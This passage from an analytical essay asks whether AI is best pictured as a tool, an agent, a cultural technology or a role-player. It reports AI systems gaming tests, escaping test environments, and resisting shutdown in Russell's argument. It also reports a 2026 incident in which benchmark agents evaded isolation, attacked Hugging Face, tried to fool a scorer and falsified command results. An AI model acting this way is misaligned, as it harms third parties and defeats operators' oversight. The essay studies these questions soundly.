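The argument also doesn't depend on AI systems lacking agency. Employees have agency, and their employers often have to pay for harm they cause at work. A legislature could accept that an AI system pursues goals and still make the company that deploys it liable for the results. A law can also define AI as a tool without specifying who is liable for the harm it causes.

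### What the rewordings change

Advocates of describing AI as a tool have suggested many replacements for the wording they dislike. The *First Monday* paper proposes "probabilistic automation" for "artificial intelligence", and suggests saying what a chatbot is "good for" instead of what it is "good at", because "good at" implies that it has skills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview that discusses Mitchell's critique, gives a similar replacement for "knows". The table shows three complete examples.

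| Original wording | Suggested wording | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT assisted students | The students used ChatGPT | Inie, Zukerman and Bender, as reported by Glessmer |
| The AI system knows the answer | The AI system's output contains that answer | *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* |
| AI verifies identity | A named contractor deploys a face-matching algorithm, with a named developer, specified training data and defined thresholds | Brookings |

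The sentence about the students changes who acts, while the one about the answer keeps the AI system but claims less about it. Brookings' version mostly adds information, and it is the hardest to write because the writer has to find out who the contractor is. That requirement is presumably part of its appeal to anyone who wants accountability.

Advocates of describing AI as a tool disagree about when it can be the subject of a sentence. Brookings accepts that systems "detect", "classify" and "rank", but wants to reserve "decide" for people and institutions. An article in The Conversation (2026) advises writers not to make AI the subject of a sentence "when it is actually a tool". Whether AI is a tool is the question in dispute, so this advice will only help writers who already think it is one.

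The rewordings also work better for some systems than for others. "The students used ChatGPT" is a fair description of students who type a question and copy out the answer. "The company used an AI system" is much less informative when the system ran for hours overnight and deleted a database. A careful advocate could write that an engineer gave the system write access to the folder at noon and that the system issued a delete command at two in the morning, which describes what each did without attributing a wish or a belief to the system.

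### Governing AI by known means

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the policy argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and think keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Their examples of "normal" technologies are electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

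Narayanan and Kapoor use "tool" to describe the relationship between a technology and a society, which differs slightly from how the earlier sections use the word. In a footnote, they set aside the separate question of whether it helps an individual user to think of a particular system as a tool or as something like an intern.

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the common worry that AI systems will become more capable, that this will give them more power, and that people will then lose control of them. Those who expect superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, tend to doubt that anyone can keep power from a very capable system, so they concentrate on alignment, which means getting the system to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, but they want to limit how much power the systems get.

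Most of the methods they list for doing this are already standard in engineering and computer security. Under the principle of least privilege, the file-cleaning system would have write access only to the folders it needed. A circuit breaker would halt it once it had deleted more than a set amount. If its designers had made its actions reversible, the company could restore the database in the morning. An auditor could have tested all these safeguards beforehand. People can take each of these measures without knowing whether the system has goals.

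Companies already apply least privilege to their employees, giving them only the access their jobs require. If the same controls work on tools, inexperienced employees and dishonest ones, then a government can adopt them for AI without first deciding which of these AI resembles. This strengthens the policy argument but weakens its link to the view of AI as a tool.

Narayanan and Kapoor want developers and deployers to have the main responsibility for preventing accidents, with regulation where market incentives are too weak. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, did better than Cruise and Uber, which were less careful and ended up closing or selling their operations. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety contributed to Waymo's success. They may be right, but they compare only four companies (the fourth is Tesla), and they concede that neither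 market forces nor regulators have worked nearly as well on social media.

This argument assumes that AI systems will not become much more capable than people who have AI to help them. The assumption is partly conceptual, because Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. But they also make two predictions that could prove false, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters more for control, since a sufficiently persuasive system might talk its overseers into lifting the limits on it. It is also hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt, for example, that getting someone to give a £20 bonus to charity reveals much about dangerous persuasion, because people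 often donate willingly.

Later in 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they restated the argument more boldly, writing that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that do the same in turn. They do not expect self-improvement to produce superintelligence, because many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system and a better design would not remove them.

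### Dangerous tools

Most people who make these arguments are worried about AI, and none of the arguments implies that it is safe. Margaryan warns that people may become dependent on AI tools and the logic built into them, which could harm their autonomy, privacy and relationships. Cosmos Institute's *Tool or Tyrant* accepts Ober and Tasioulas's phrase "intelligent tool" but still warns of a "soft despotism", in which centralizing forces gradually weaken people's autonomy. Bender and Inie link humanlike chatbots to delusions and disastrous attempts at therapy. In a 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender also urged scholars to speak up about exploitative labour practices and environmental damage.

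Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to worsen inequality, concentrate power and enable mass surveillance. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, these harms matter far more than the catastrophes that dominate discussion of superintelligence, because the harms come from people and organizations using AI to advance their own interests. They also take deliberate misuse seriously. A request for a persuasive email can look the same to a model whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so they would rely mainly on email filters, browser protections and training for recipients.

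Someone who sees AI as a tool for these reasons may therefore consider it as dangerous as someone who sees it as an agent does, but fear different things. A survey that asks only how dangerous AI is would not capture this difference. Glessmer, who found the *First Monday* paper persuasive, has decided to say "AI products" instead of "AI tools", because "tools" makes them sound like gifts to humanity when companies sell them for profit.

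### When the instrument does what nobody intended

The obvious objection to calling AI a tool is that a tool can follow its instructions and still do something no user wanted. Wiener made this point in 1960 with the example of a machine in charge of a nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this can happen, and call it misalignment, but they argue that a system with this flaw would rarely get far enough to cause a catastrophe.

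"AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If the robot took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. The paper argues that such a machine would fail long before it controlled anything important, because organizations hand over important decisions only after a system has proved reliable in less important ones.

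A system might also behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception, and limits on the system's access still apply if they miss something. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero.

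Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in early tests is hard to reconcile with some of their own examples. Epic, a medical software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed highly accurate in the company's own validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool had learned from information that would not be available in real use, including whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tests were misleading even though no deception was involved. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why hospitals and other cautious institutions adopt AI slowly, which is fair, but it also shows that a flawed system passed its tests and reached patients. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to their essay, argues that even if the effects of AI arrive gradually, that does not show that AI is continuous with past technologies.

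In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported an intrusion into its systems (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that the AI agents involved had started inside an OpenAI test of cyber capabilities, and that investigators recovered about 17,600 of their actions, spread over four and a half days. Dubach denies that this number makes them a "rogue AI", and separates what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. An advocate of describing AI as a tool would say much the same and ask who was responsible for the agents being able to leave the test.

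The question is sensible, but the incident is still a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to the paperclip scenario, because the harm began in a test. They could reply that tests need the same access limits as deployed systems. But then more of the safety work would have to happen during development, whereas their essay locates the risks of AI primarily in deployment.

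## The case that the tool picture hides what AI systems do

Someone can hold OpenAI fully responsible for the intrusion at Hugging Face and still think "tool" is a misleading word for the agents that carried it out. Critics of the tool picture mostly object that it makes people bad at predicting what AI systems will do. A hammer does nothing when left unattended, so a person who pictures an AI system as a hammer is unlikely to ask what it will do unattended. That may be the most useful question to ask about a system that chooses its own means.

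The critics think the tool picture invites four inferences: that an AI system does only what someone tells it to do, that it causes harm only when a user means harm, that people can always switch it off, and that it has no motive to do anything because it has no feelings. *The enduring tool metaphor in AI discourse* (Crul, 2023) describes much the same assumptions: tools have no desire or intent, they never trick us, they stay where we leave them, and we can power them down. All four inferences are true of hammers and nearly true of spreadsheets, but they may be false when developers have trained a system to achieve goals and users let it work out how.

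### Doing what it is told

In ordinary software a programmer writes the rules, so it is roughly true that the program does only what someone told it to do. To make a modern AI system, developers instead set up a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, and score its results on a huge number of tasks. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, without anyone writing down the behaviour itself.

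This leaves room for two kinds of error. The score may not match what the developers wanted, for example if a system asked to make a program pass its tests can earn full marks by rewriting the tests. The system may also learn something that scores well in training but goes wrong elsewhere, as Epic's sepsis tool did. Users also leave details out of their requests. Someone who asks a system to "tidy up the files" has not specified which files matter, so the system fills that in from its training.

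*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two examples of systems taking initiative. OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and another OpenAI model came up with a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The page also claims that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. The two examples show that a system can do something nobody told it to do, but they can't establish a general trend.

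A defender of the tool picture could correctly answer, as Samuel did, that people supplied the training procedure and everything else follows from it. This may settle who is responsible, but it does not help a manager predict which files an AI system will delete overnight.

### Harm without a malicious user

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave participants a story in which an ordinary user asks an AI system to make money, and the system hacks bank accounts to do it. The user's goal was harmless but the system chose harmful means, much as in Wiener's example of the machine that wins a nuclear war. The story is fictional, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems also started out in a company's test rather than in a criminal's hands.

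Even when a crime is involved, the criminal may not be the user. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), which argues that risks rise as people give systems more autonomy, describes "hijacking", in which a malicious third party instructs someone else's agent to send out confidential information. The third party can then use the information to damage the user's finances or reputation, or to find more victims. Vetting the system's users would not prevent this.

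The critics can accept that misuse is common and serious, but they say it calls for different safeguards from a system that pursues its own goals. *AGI isn't just a technology* argues that there is a "huge difference" between something that decides to kill a person and plans how to do it, and something that kills by accident or misuse. A guard rail that prevents accidents may not stop a system pursuing a goal, because the system may look for a way around it.

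### The off switch

Being able to switch a machine off may not be enough to make it safe. Wiener had already warned that people might realise too late that they should do so, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell adds that the system itself may have a reason to stop them. His example is a robot sent to fetch coffee. Even if nobody has built in a fear of death, the robot has a reason to stay on, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is switched off.

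The argument covers almost any goal because the calculation behind it does not depend on what the task is. Suppose a system will complete its task with probability p if it keeps running, but cannot complete it once someone switches it off, which will happen with probability s. Its chance of success is (1 − s)p if it leaves the switch alone and p if it disables the switch. With p at 90 percent and s at 20 percent, disabling the switch raises the chance of success from 72 percent to 90 percent. If the effort of disabling the switch lowers the chance of success by c, disabling it still improves the system's chances overall whenever sp is greater than c.

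Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on AI risk, described "convergent instrumental drives" to a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to the record on openparliament.ca. He said that a system trying to accomplish a task may acquire other goals that nobody trained into it, including self-preservation, because they are useful for almost anything it might be pursuing.

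The calculation assumes that the system takes the switch into account, can interfere with it, and has no goal except completing the task. These assumptions may not hold. A chess program may have no goal except winning, but it can only make legal chess moves, so it can't stop anyone from unplugging it. Developers might also avoid the problem by giving a system a different kind of goal. Russell himself favours systems that are uncertain about what people want. Such a system would treat a person reaching for the switch as evidence that continuing would be a mistake, so it would have a reason to allow the shutdown.

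*Why Instrumental Goals are not a big AI Safety Problem* doubts that future systems will have a single overarching goal. They may consist of many components, each with a goal too narrow to give it any interest in the off switch. The post also points out that off switches are ordinary in software. Some programs, for instance, turn themselves off if they have not heard from "home base" for a few seconds. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) criticises the mathematical results that others have offered as support for the claim that artificial agents will seek power.

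These objections are reasons to think an AI system is less likely to resist its operators, but they do not show that people can always switch it off. A program shuts down when it loses contact only if somebody designed it to and it cannot change that design. Someone who has inferred from the tool picture that people can always switch a system off may see no need to check either condition.

### Motives without feelings

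Dennett's intentional stance is one answer to readers who accept the arithmetic but object that a robot does not really want coffee. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do, often using a chess-playing computer as an example. From the physical stance, one would work out the computer's next move from the voltages in its circuits, which is hopeless in practice. From the design stance, one would reason from how the program works, and might have to follow its code through millions of positions. From the intentional stance, one assumes that the program wants to win and knows the rules and where the pieces are, then works out what it ought to do.

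When a player's knight attacks a chess program's queen, the player can predict within seconds that the program will move the queen, capture the knight or make a bigger threat of its own. This works for almost any strong program, even one whose code the player has never seen. Thinking of the program as a tool that follows its instructions is accurate, but it doesn't help the player predict the move. Samuel denied that machines have a will, but asking which move was best for his checkers program would still have helped anyone trying to beat it.

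On Dennett's account, people are justified in taking the intentional stance towards a thing, which means treating it as having beliefs and goals, when this predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do. This isn't justified for a hammer, because saying that it wants to lie still predicts nothing that physics doesn't already predict. It is justified for a chess program, even if the program isn't conscious and doesn't mind losing. If a bug makes the program freeze, the design stance, which considers how the program is built, will predict its behaviour better. Whether the intentional stance is justified therefore depends on what is being predicted.

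Philosophers disagree about whether a system that people can predict in this way really has goals. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* considers both the realist view of agency and the instrumentalist view that talk of goals is a useful way to make predictions. A manager deciding which folders to lock would make the same decision under either view.

The main objection to describing AI systems in terms of goals is that doing so implies human motives. People who hear that a system "wants" to keep running may imagine ambition, resentment or a fear of death, but Russell's argument supports none of these. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One named the idea of AI developing consciousness and trying to eliminate humans "like many movies". Another wrote that large language models,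 the systems behind today's chatbots, have no intrinsic motivations or objectives.

The critics can reply that they need only a thin, functional sense of "goal". In this sense, a system has a goal if it brings about a certain result in varied circumstances and tries another route when something blocks the first. The company with the missing database could test for this by withdrawing the system's write access to a folder and watching whether the system reports the problem or looks for another account that still has access. If it looked for another account, it would be pursuing a goal in the sense that matters to the company, whether or not it felt frustrated.

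This reply limits what the critics can claim. Someone who uses the thin sense can predict only what the system's design or past behaviour supports, so a system's persistence in deleting files is weak evidence that it would resist being switched off. A careful writer who mentions an AI's goals may also leave readers thinking that it has feelings, since Pauketat and colleagues found that calling an AI autonomous made it seem more sentient.

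Harari's remark that AI is the first technology able to make its own decisions is the popular version of the critics' view. If he means decisions only in the thin sense, "first" is hard to defend, because Samuel's program was choosing its own moves in the 1950s. Systems can now do more kinds of things, and those things matter more. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), whose definition Carro and Lagnado adopt, treat agency as a matter of degree. They define AI agents as systems that can pursue goals in several domains, with little outside control and through increasingly complex and consequential actions. The definition does not mention consciousness or feeling. By this definition, the cleanup system is closer to being an agent than a chess program, which chooses every move without supervision but is barely an agent because it acts in a single domain.

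### The dispute over "tool AI"

If the danger comes from agents, developers could try to build only tools. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised this idea in 2011 and developed it in a later essay, which *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes at length. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but has no reason to trick the driver into taking it. A tool in his sense calculates which action would most increase some quantity, then shows the user the result. An agent makes the same calculation but then carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that most software already kept the calculation as a separate step, and that even a very advanced AI could run as a tool and would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

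A tool version of the cleanup system would list the files it recommends deleting and wait. This would probably have saved the database if someone had read the list. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* notes that users who trust a system check it less, and that a summary may omit the drawback people would care about most.

Showing information is also harder to separate from acting than the Google Maps example suggests. A commenter in the discussion *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent", if we taboo the words?* considers a program that searches for the most effective medical report and chooses one so frightening that the patient kills himself, which counts as a success because the disease is gone. The commenter would call this program an agent, since a true tool would work out its answer independently of how the reader will react. But the commenter admits that the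 more exact this distinction becomes, the less confident we can be that almost all powerful AIs will be tools. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan may well propose one in which the AI itself acts, because the AI is one of its owner's most effective resources.

One of Gwern Branwen's two arguments in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* for expecting agents to outcompete tools is economic. If a person's checks take half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the process. The person may also add little. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, Branwen writes, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square, increasingly decided games. He expects law and fear of disaster to slow the adoption of agents, but not to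 remove the pressure to adopt them.

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and what to look up will learn more efficiently than one that cannot. He adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act. This assumes that the agent has learned when to decline, which is what the cleanup system got wrong. Branwen counts a network's choice of which parts of its input to focus on as an action. But Karnofsky was worried about actions in the outside world, so a network that only directs its own attention could still be a tool in his sense.

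The spread of AI agents by 2026 supports Branwen's economic argument. Developers now sell systems that carry out tasks as well as advise on them, and *Aren't AIs just tools?* gives the reason he predicted, that this makes business sense and users want it. The evidence for his argument about intelligence is more mixed. The language models inside these agents acquired much of their ability by learning to predict a fixed body of text, which involves no action in the world, although developers then train them further by rewarding successful behaviour. Branwen was struck by how well GPT-3, an early model trained only to predict text, could imitate an agent.

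Karnofsky was right that people can separate the two steps. A company can still require its cleanup system to ask before it deletes anything. But an employee tired of approving deletions can often remove that requirement by changing a setting, which makes the system an agent without changing the model inside it. Whether such a system is a tool depends partly on how people choose to run it, and calling it a tool makes that choice sound like a permanent feature of the software.

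### How people who dismiss AI risk reason

Critics of the tool picture also claim that people who dismiss AI risk do so because they picture AI as a tool. The critics have mostly argued for this without measuring it. The best evidence on the general public is in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities asked a sample of Americans whether they agreed and why, then sorted the reasons given by the 31 percent who disagreed.

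Each of the four inferences appears in the answers. One person wrote of AI that "It will only do as programed". Another thought AI was an issue because it is "a tool that can be used for harm", not because it could cause extinction. A third did not see why the computer running a dangerous AI "cannot just be shut off". A fourth thought AI was unlikely to have a reason to take over because it has no emotions.

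But such answers were uncommon. Only 8.8 percent of those who disagreed wrote that AI would stay under human control, and some of them were thinking of regulation. Another 5 percent thought it was not sentient, intelligent or autonomous enough to do harm. Far more thought that other problems such as climate change mattered more (36 percent) or that AI was not a threat yet (21.6 percent). The tool picture may be more common than the first two figures suggest, since 23.4 percent denied that AI would cause extinction and many of them gave no further reason. Rethink Priorities also did not sort the comments of people who agreed with the statement. Some of them may think of AI as a tool too, in which case the tool picture would not explain why the others disagreed.

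Other surveys of the public are little help because so few people dismiss the risk. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 57 percent of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high. Only 6 percent rated them as low, too few for Pew to analyse their reasons.

AI researchers have been more sceptical. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 of them in mid-2024 and asked for their single biggest worry about AI. Only 3 percent named existential risk and 4 percent named alignment and control, while 10.6 percent named malicious use and 9.9 percent other misuse. One called AI "a powerful tool which can be misused in the wrong hands". O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology. Respondents could name only one worry, though, so a researcher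 who answered "misuse" may also think that AI could do harm without being misused.

Field's survey tests the claim most directly. He asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements drawn from objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews. About 37 percent agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives", and 35 percent that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Experts who agreed with one of these statements tended to agree with the other, and to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field calls this cluster the "AI as controllable tool" view and contrasts it with an "AI as uncontrollable agent" view, whose holders expect advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation.

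The critics would predict this pattern, but it has other possible explanations. Someone irritated by talk of catastrophe may agree with every sceptical statement on the list, whatever their picture of AI. Respondents from industry also leaned slightly towards agreeing both that future AIs will be tools without drives and that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, so the two views are not strict opposites. About 10 percent of the people Field contacted replied, and he warns that those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

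Field also found that experts who knew the research on AI safety were less likely to hold the tool view. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than people, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. He suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Yet participants' views hardly changed after they each read one of four short passages, including one by Russell on the dangers of misaligned AI. Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so he could easily have missed a modest effect.

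## Other pictures of AI, and which picture predicts best

Some researchers think both sides of this dispute start from the wrong comparison. If a large language model is more like a market than a hammer or an assistant, then asking whether it is a tool or an agent may not make much sense.

### Models as markets and libraries

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) calls the debate about large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". Cultural technologies such as writing, print and internet search let people use information that others have gathered. Social technologies such as markets and bureaucracies also condense that information into something people can act on. A baker, for example, needs to know only the price of wheat, which summarizes harvests and transport costs that no single person could keep track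 of. The summary is "lossy", meaning that nobody could reconstruct the harvests from the price. On this view, large models condense written and pictured culture into a similarly lossy summary that people can use.

In their example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. They suggest that people see an agent in the chatbot because stories have always passed on information through invented characters such as Peter Rabbit. People also talk about markets and states as agents.

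This picture raises questions that the other two tend to leave out. Writers and publishers need each other, but each side gains when the other's services are cheap, and Farrell and colleagues expect the same conflict between AI companies and the people whose work their models summarize. They also worry that models will make culture more uniform, because a model tends to be most accurate in situations that are common in its training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. Earlier societies limited the harms of print with libel law and those of banking with deposit insurance, but only after people pushed for these institutions. Farrell and colleagues also distinguish large models from steam and electricity, which changed culture but are not ways of organizing what people know. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, use electricity as one of their main comparisons.

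The picture leaves out anything a system does on its own during a task, such as looking for a way around a restriction, because a library catalogue does nothing like that. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that some systems are "more agentive" than large models, and they see no reason in principle why an artificial agent could not exist. But they reserve the word "agent" for things that perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in and design new goals. In 2025 they thought all AI systems were very far from this, and that more data and computing power would not turn large models into agents. One of them, Shalizi (2025), wrote that the models are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". He and Farrell kept this view in their May 2026 essay *AI as Social Technology*, which calls it a category error to think of large models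 as self-motivated agents in the making.

### Models as players of parts

In *Role play with large language models* (*Nature*, 2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest thinking of a chatbot as an improviser that plays whatever character suits the conversation so far. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who says "I've thought of something" has usually settled on an object, but a chatbot may not have. If the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. Likewise, the conversation may have a range of possible characters behind it rather than a single one, and that range narrows as the conversation continues.

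This lets people keep using words like "believes" and "wants" about the character without applying them to the model. A chatbot that begs a user not to switch it off may be playing one of the many fictional machines that have done so. Shanahan and his co-authors do not find this reassuring, because a system that plays a thief and has access to a bank account can take real money.

The role-play picture highlights how much a system's behaviour depends on its instructions and on what it has just read. It is less helpful for understanding ability, since a system can play a chess master well only if it can find good moves. It is also less helpful for understanding habits that training has made strong enough to appear in every role. To predict anything with this picture, one also has to guess which character the system will play.

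### Comparisons for different purposes

In her 2024 *Science* essay *The metaphors of artificial intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell argues that the field's metaphors affect how researchers study AI systems and how people apply the law to them. For instance, researchers who think of a model as a mind tend to give it tests designed for human minds and to interpret a high score as they would a person's.

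Copyright lawsuits give a good example of how metaphors can matter in law. Matthijs Maas's LawAI review, *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, describes lawsuits in which artists called image generators "sophisticated collage tools" that hold compressed copies of their pictures. Others answered that a generator is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, which sounds much less like copying. Farrell and colleagues call large models lossy JPEGs of their training data, after the common compressed image format. That comparison seems closer to the collage, although they were not writing about copyright.

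Maas sorts his 55 analogies by whether they describe what AI is, how it works or how people relate to it, among other things. The first group includes the comparison with markets, the second includes "agent", and the third includes "tool". One system can therefore be an agent in how it operates and a tool in relation to its owner. The two camps may disagree partly because they treat answers to different questions as incompatible.

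Maas also holds that a metaphor cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. This seems right for someone drafting a statute, who may want one comparison for liability and another for copyright. But when the purpose is to predict what a system will do next, a metaphor can lead to wrong predictions, as the valve theory of the thermostat does.

### What happened in July 2026

The intrusion at Hugging Face is a useful case for comparing the pictures because we have two long accounts of it, both from August 2026. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

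OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness. The company had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

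Agents stuck on such tasks began to probe their surroundings, and some found a way to leave messages for others. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed.

The two accounts differ on what the agents were looking for. According to OpenAI, they were trying to cheat by finding solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But the agents believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Most of the attacking agents seem to have been looking for clues about how to fool this check, which OpenAI had not in fact set up.

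The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysts classified around 60 percent as mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and roughly 30 percent as mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. But 89 of the 100 had shown some interest in solutions or records, and the investigators say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

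The evidence about motives comes mostly from the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do, which may not give the real causes of its behaviour. There was also far too much of this text for the three investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part. Greenblatt (2026) estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that this model accounted for about 5 percent of the activity. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained command results that the agents had falsified, although the falsifications the investigators noticed were small, obvious tests. Readers discussing the investigation on LessWrong complained about all of these problems, and about OpenAI's power to redact the text.

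### Four pictures of one incident

The table reconstructs what each picture would have led someone to expect. A person who knows the outcome can easily make such expectations look more accurate than they would have been.

| Picture | What one would have expected | What it explains afterwards | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Agents fail at impossible tasks and stop; harm comes from misuse or a faulty setup | The disabled safeguards, the broken tasks and the warnings that staff missed | Why agents found a new route after OpenAI had blocked an old one |
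| Agent | Agents that cannot succeed one way try another, including tricking the scorer | The persistence, and an attack based on a false belief about the scorer | Why agents gave up their own chances to help others |
| Cultural technology | Fluent use of methods that people have written about, and poor results on anything new | Where much of the agents' knowledge of hacking came from | The discovery of unknown weaknesses, and conclusions that agents revised on new evidence |
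| Role play | Behaviour that changes with the instructions and the company | The excited tone, and the talk of teams and sacrifice | How the agents became so capable, and why they played this part and not another |

The tool picture best predicts what people did. On June 27 a monitoring system alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in an earlier run of the same benchmark, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After a worse episode in early July, the company took the affected service offline, blocked the weak points it knew of and resumed testing on July 7. By July 8, agents had found another way to leave messages and another to reach the internet.

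This resembles the withdrawn-access test for a goal in the thin sense, though the agents active after July 7 were not the ones OpenAI had cut off. OpenAI says the model behind most of the activity trained during weeks when agents were already leaving one another messages, so some agents may have been repeating a habit more than planning.

Anyone who pictured each agent as protecting its own chance of success would have underestimated how much the agents helped one another. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help others cheat. Some reasoned that their own chances were close to zero anyway, so they gave up little by volunteering. But Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. OpenAI thinks the agents learned to cooperate in training, where they worked in teams and did better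 by helping one another.

The agents worked hard to deceive the automatic scorer, but the investigators found only rare, weak signs that they tried to hide from people. The investigators warn that their scans could have missed stronger examples. A reader who expected a machine conspiracy against humanity would therefore also have been mostly wrong about whom the agents would try to deceive. However, no agent in the transcripts tried to alert a human.

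The incident is hardest to explain with the cultural technology picture. When their computing environments kept restarting, the agents first blamed memory errors, then dropped that theory as they found counterexamples. One agent built a logging system to distinguish between rival explanations. The agents seem to have shown three of the four abilities that Farrell and colleagues reserve for agents: acting on a changing world, modelling it and revising the model. It is less clear whether they showed the fourth, designing new goals, since most of what they did was aimed at passing a test that OpenAI had set.

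Farrell and colleagues could reply that a language model connected to tools and left to run for days is one of the "more agentive systems" they set aside. That would be fair, but companies now sell such systems, so the picture would explain little about a growing share of AI. They might also point out that people had written down most of what the agents knew about hacking. But some of the behaviour came from rewards during training. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing it. The agent found a way to copy the hidden original and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. In one training run that OpenAI reviewed, this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common as the run went on, which would not happen if the agent were only a summary of human writing.

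The role-play picture fits the way the agents wrote. One greeted the message board with "OH MY GOD!", and another justified continuing the attack with "task impossible, peers doing it". A commenter in the LessWrong discussion noticed parallels with "The Terrarium", a story on the same site in which agents also press those with little budget left to sacrifice themselves. Nobody has shown that the model was trained on the story, and a group of agents with limited budgets might arrive at the same idea without it.

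An evaluation that OpenAI built after the incident provides better support. It measures how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. A large drop would be expected if a model plays the part its instructions suggest. But an employee who has just heard the rules may also behave better, and OpenAI changed the software along with the instructions, so the drop does not show which picture is right.

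### How people worded it

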